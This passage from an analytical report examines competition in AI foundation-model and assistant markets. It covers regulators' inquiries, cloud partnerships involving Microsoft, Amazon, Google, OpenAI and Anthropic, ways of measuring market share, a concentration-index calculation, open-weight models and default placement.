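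This is the strongest public evidence that an investor influenced its AI partner, but the CMA did not assess harm to competition. It said its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no concerns.

The CMA also based its decision partly on changes that Microsoft and OpenAI made in January 2025, more than a year after the inquiry opened. Some critics suspected that the government had pressed regulators to favour growth. In TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove accuses big technology companies of persuading the prime minister to "defang" the CMA. But the new terms did reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, so the decision can be explained without political interference.

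In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité called for more transparency about minority stakes in the sector. This would help because authorities can't examine a stake they don't know about, but the British cases show that transparency isn't always enough. The CMA knew about all of these deals and still had no power to rule on the effects of four of them.

### More suppliers, larger commitments

The arrangements of 2024 have since changed a great deal. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing capacity. It kept the first right to supply new capacity, and OpenAI could use other providers for whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI's API still had to run on Microsoft's cloud.

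Microsoft (2026) announced a broader revision in April 2026:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally launch first on Azure.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap.
- Microsoft stops paying a share of revenue to OpenAI.

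Index.vn, a news site, reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in an April memo that the company's partnership with Microsoft limited its reach among business customers. It also reports that Amazon had agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn expanded an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

Anthropic added suppliers too. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon invested another $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Anthropic committed $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the Associated Press's *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS* (2026). That averages $10 billion a year, over 12 times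 the annual rate of its 2023 promise.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that it had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, much of which it must pay however little it uses, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended filing put the minimum at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

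"Circular spending" describes only part of the money. Amazon has invested or promised up to $33 billion in Anthropic, less than a third of what Anthropic owes it according to the filing. Microsoft has promised up to $5 billion, about a ninth of Anthropic's commitment to it. Anthropic will have to get most of the money from customers, lenders or other investors.

The new deals weaken the fear that one provider could trap a leading developer. OpenAI and Anthropic can each turn to another supplier for new capacity, which gives them more bargaining power. There is also much less reason for the CMA's concern that Microsoft would keep OpenAI's models from competing clouds. Smaller cloud providers have gained large customers. Nscale and Lambda, for example, supply Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own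 data centres.

Anthropic is still locked in by contract, though to several suppliers. It can choose where to buy additional computing, but it can't easily get out of its existing commitments. A November amendment put its total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave with little or no notice. If its sales slowed, it would still owe the cloud providers, and they might be able to demand better terms or a larger stake.

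The information problem also remains when developers add suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft now each have financial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each could learn about two leading developers that compete with each other and with its own models. The new deals also do little for start-ups outside them. If computing power is scarce, commitments this large could leave less for everyone else, whichever cloud provider supplies it.

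## How concentrated the market is

In April 2024 the CMA warned that a few large technology companies could shape the whole sector to suit themselves, even though many foundation models were available. It cited a Stanford count of over 330, more than 120 of which had come out since the CMA's first report seven months earlier.

Both can be true, because many models can depend on a few companies. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and distributes its models. It also competes with Anthropic through its own assistant, Gemini, on phones that run Google's Android software. This is an example of vertical integration, in which one firm operates at several stages of the same supply chain.

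### The CMA's three risks

The CMA's strongest concerns were about Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. It described three linked risks:

- Firms that control what developers need to make models, such as computing power, data and expertise, may restrict access to protect themselves from competition.
- Firms with powerful positions in existing products, such as phones, search engines and office software, could use them to distort people's choice of AI services.
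- Partnerships between major companies could strengthen the market power they already have or extend it to new areas.

Microsoft is an example of how the risks connect. In 2024 it was building Copilot, an assistant that ran partly on OpenAI's models, into Office, Windows and its search engine, Bing. It was also the only company other than OpenAI to offer OpenAI's models on its cloud platform. A rival assistant would have had to win over office workers who already had Copilot in the software they used all day. The CMA accepted that such integration can also benefit users.

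The CMA also counted over 90 partnerships involving the five companies or the chip designer Nvidia. It used "partnership" for investments, supply deals and distribution deals alike, so the count doesn't measure how strong the ties were. The CMA thought some of the partnerships might be essential to the success of independent developers.

The danger would be greatest if the market "tipped" to one or a few suppliers. This could happen if assistants improve greatly with more user data, or if people benefit from using the same assistant as everyone else. The CMA left open whether AI markets would work this way.

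The CMA responded with six principles and urged companies to follow them. "Access" means developers can get data, computing power and expertise without undue restrictions. "Diversity" means a range of models and business models, and "choice" means customers are free to switch. "Fair dealing" means no anticompetitive bundling or self-preferencing (favouring one's own products). "Transparency" covers information about AI's risks and benefits, and "accountability" means each firm is responsible for what it controls. Any pressure to follow the principles came from the CMA's other powers, such as merger control.

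### The advantages of integrated firms

Two years after its first opinion, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, returned to the subject with *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), which covers AI agents. The Autorité uses this term for assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It opened the inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026, received about 40 replies to a public consultation, and again did not rule on whether anyone had broken the law. It excluded the relationship between agents and search engines, which is a large gap because Google is a leading competitor in this market.

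The Autorité found that launching an assistant is easier than attracting users to it. A newcomer can build on another company's model, as even Amazon and Apple do for some products. But it has to compete with companies that can put their assistants in products people already use. Gemini can come preinstalled on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft can put Copilot in Word and Excel, and Meta's assistant is available in WhatsApp, which has three billion users.

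Contributors to the consultation feared tying, which means making customers take one product to get another. If an office software package already includes an assistant, a competitor that charges €20 a month can lose even with a better product, because customers have to think it is worth €20 a month more than the one they get at no extra charge. One contributor predicted that suppliers would later sell the assistant separately at a high price, once their rivals had gone. The Autorité treated this as a possible future risk and did not find that any company had done it.

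The built-in assistant may also work better. It can often reach a user's documents, calendar and email more directly than an outside assistant, which depends on the connections the software company provides.

Data can add to the advantage. A popular assistant collects more questions and more signs of whether users liked the answers, and its owner can use these to improve it. A company with a search engine also has experience in finding and ranking reliable web pages. But the advantage varies by use. An assistant for a company's employees may depend more on that company's own files than on Google's data. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed under the Digital Markets Act that Google share search data with AI chatbot providers.

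People don't gain directly when a friend joins ChatGPT, so AI assistants lack one feature that helped social networks become dominant. The Autorité did see indirect effects, because a large audience attracts advertisers and developers, who make the service more useful. In *Contested Ground*, the consultancy Charles River Associates also found that the economics of generative AI differ meaningfully from those of earlier internet businesses, though it called its findings "both encouraging and cautionary".

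The large clouds are an important way for business customers to get access to AI models. The Autorité compared five model platforms and found that, on 1 June 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude, but only Google offered Gemini. The two French clouds in the comparison, Scaleway and OVH, offered none of the American proprietary models listed. The Autorité again asked the Commission to consider regulating these platforms under the Digital Markets Act.

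### A market without agreed boundaries

None of the three original studies defined a market for foundation models or calculated companies' shares of one. The CMA counted models and partnerships, the Autorité thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about market boundaries, and FTC staff described three deals. The studies therefore gave reasons why the market might become concentrated but did not establish that it was, and they provided no baseline figure for measuring later changes.

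Calculating market shares requires deciding which products compete with each other and what to count. A bank, for example, might or might not regard a model it can download and run itself as a substitute for one it rents from OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four possible measures of share, each with obvious gaps.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
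|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What customers pay | Free use, and models that companies run on their own machines |
| Tokens processed | How much work models do | The value of that work; private use that nobody reports |
| Downloads | Interest in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download | Closed models, and how much people use a model after downloading it |
| Web traffic | Visits to chatbots' websites | Phone apps, and models inside other software |

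The measures disagree because people use models differently. Somebody who asks a free chatbot for a recipe adds to web traffic but pays nothing. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model adds one download, even if thousands of employees use it. According to research cited by the Autorité, a task done by an agent can consume up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. A company that sells agents to programmers could therefore process the most tokens while having few users.

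Lawyers normally define a market, calculate shares and then assess market power. Thomas argues that where nobody can measure the whole market, these steps merge into a single analysis of competition and its effects. For example, an authority might ask customers what they would do if their supplier raised its price. He calls for more research of this kind, especially surveys. The approach makes sense, but it loses a practical advantage of shares, which authorities often rely on because they are quicker to establish than effects.

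### What the 84% figure measures

In its 2026 opinion, the Autorité reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than 84% of the world's AI agent sector in May. The figure comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower, and the Autorité took it from an article on the French technology site 01net.

The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) identifies the measure as a share of monthly users. It therefore does not show who earns the most money or does the most work. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the numbers behind it:

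| Assistant | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% |

Dividing each assistant's number of users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion every time. This total appears to be the sum of all the assistants' users, which would count somebody who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. The estimates are also uncertain. Google said in May that Gemini had more than 900 million monthly users, over a third more than Sensor Tower estimated.

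Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If three firms divided 84% of a market equally, they alone would contribute:

3 × 28² = 2,352

That is the lowest possible figure for three firms with 84% between them, because any unequal split gives a higher one. Sensor Tower's shares give:

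46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 3,026

The remaining 15.6% of users would add at most 243 to the index, even if they all belonged to one company, so the index is between about 3,030 and 3,270. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

This calculation does not prove that any of the three has market power, meaning the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing too many customers. It assumes that AI assistants form a market of their own, which no authority has established. It also counts each user as belonging to one company, although the Autorité found that people and businesses often use several assistants. If ChatGPT got worse, many of its users could open Gemini instead. US agencies use the index mainly to judge mergers, and they also consider how much a merger would raise it.

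Shares can also change quickly. ChatGPT had more than half of the users until January 2026. It lost share both to Gemini, which Google can promote through its phone operating system and office software, and to Claude, whose developer has neither. OpenAI's falling share is therefore good evidence of rivalry but weak evidence against the authorities' fear that the largest technology companies will extend their power.

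### Prices, changing leaders and open models

The most recent optimistic study is *Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The trade association's members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, so it has a clear interest in the result. RBB found that prices were falling sharply, that rivals kept overtaking market leaders, and that start-ups were capturing most new revenue from applications. It concluded that regulators should stay vigilant but avoid broad intervention in advance.

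Independent data support the claim about prices. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of about 13 each year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026).

Competition is probably one reason for falling prices, but better chips and more efficient models also cut costs, and even a monopolist usually passes on some of its savings. To separate the effect of competition from that of lower costs, an authority would need to know suppliers' profit margins. Customers' bills can rise even as prices fall, because customers ask for more. The Autorité cites a study that put the cost of an AI response at 4 cents in 2023 and the average cost of a complex task done by an agent at $1.20 in 2026.

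The top-ranked model does change. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall in late October 2026, when only selected users had access to it. By mid-November, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. These changes put pressure on all three companies, but the same three have 84% of the users, so a change of leader does not mean the market is opening up to others.

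Open-weight models are better evidence that outsiders can compete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in early December. Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If a leading developer doubled its prices, many customers could switch to an open model roughly as good as the one they were using earlier in the year. This limits what the leaders can charge for everything except their newest capabilities. But customers would still need computing power to run the open model, and many would rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

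Benchmarks cannot test RBB's claim about start-ups. The claim's importance depends partly on which companies count as start-ups. If OpenAI and Anthropic do, start-ups could take most of the revenue even in a highly concentrated market. If the term means smaller companies that build on other developers' models, their success shows that entry is possible, but they still depend on suppliers that may also compete with them. The Autorité noted that a supplier controls the model's updates and can raise its price. Some companies reduce this risk by using several models.

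Other observers disagree about how worrying this concentration is. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a paper for the European think tank cep, Küsters and Kullas (2026) found that many of the concerns they had raised in 2024 had come true and that computing power was still the biggest bottleneck. They also found that the use of efficient open-source models had risen dramatically. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), in its comments on the French inquiry, questioned whether AI markets would follow the same path as earlier digital platforms.

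### Defaults and access to users

Gemini may have gained users because it improved, because Google put it in front of them, or both. Sensor Tower's totals do not show which explanation is right, and prices and benchmark scores do not show why people use a particular assistant.

Some evidence suggests that a large existing audience is not enough to make an assistant a market leader. Neither Microsoft nor Meta is among the three leaders, despite the reach of Office and WhatsApp, although user counts may miss people who use their assistants inside other products. OpenAI also seems to have been disappointed with ChatGPT's place in Siri, Apple's voice assistant. According to press reports cited by the Autorité, it thought Apple had given ChatGPT too little exposure, so being a default may help an assistant only if people notice it.

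Authorities have nonetheless acted where a company tried to shut competitors out. In October 2025 Meta introduced terms that would have barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp starting in January 2026. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, and in June 2026 the European Commission imposed interim measures to restore rivals' access while it investigates. These orders are temporary and do not settle whether Meta broke the law, but they concern something a company did, unlike most of the risks in the market studies.

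Amazon has blocked AI agents made by Google, Meta, OpenAI and the smaller AI company Perplexity from its online shop. In March 2026 it won a court order against automated purchases by Perplexity's agent, though the order was on hold pending an appeal when the Autorité published its opinion. Amazon argues that it must be able to identify agents to protect its customers. Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising revenue.

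Assistants can also influence which shops and websites people find. To explore this, the Autorité put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2026. It asked 350 opening questions about electronics, household appliances, transport or hotels, and 200 follow-ups requesting specific offers. It sent them through the companies' APIs, so the answers may differ from those in the ordinary apps.

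ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the opening questions but almost never cited it. Gemini's most frequent source was YouTube, which Google owns. It consulted YouTube for 68 of the questions, compared with 30 for ChatGPT. YouTube has many product reviews, and Gemini consulted the French retailer Cdiscount almost as often, so this may not be a sign of self-preferencing. The Autorité did not accuse Google of favouring its own site and warned that the results had no statistical significance. The test does show that the choice of assistant affects which sources shape the answer.

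Switching assistants is becoming easier in one respect. Since spring 2026, Claude and Gemini have let new users import what another assistant had learned about them. The user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant and copies its answer into the new one. But the old assistant's developer could block such requests, and the method doesn't keep both assistants up to date for someone who uses two.

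Comparing what people use before and after a default changes would give better evidence on defaults. Apple reportedly planned to open Siri to assistants other than ChatGPT in September 2026, which would allow such a comparison among iPhone users.
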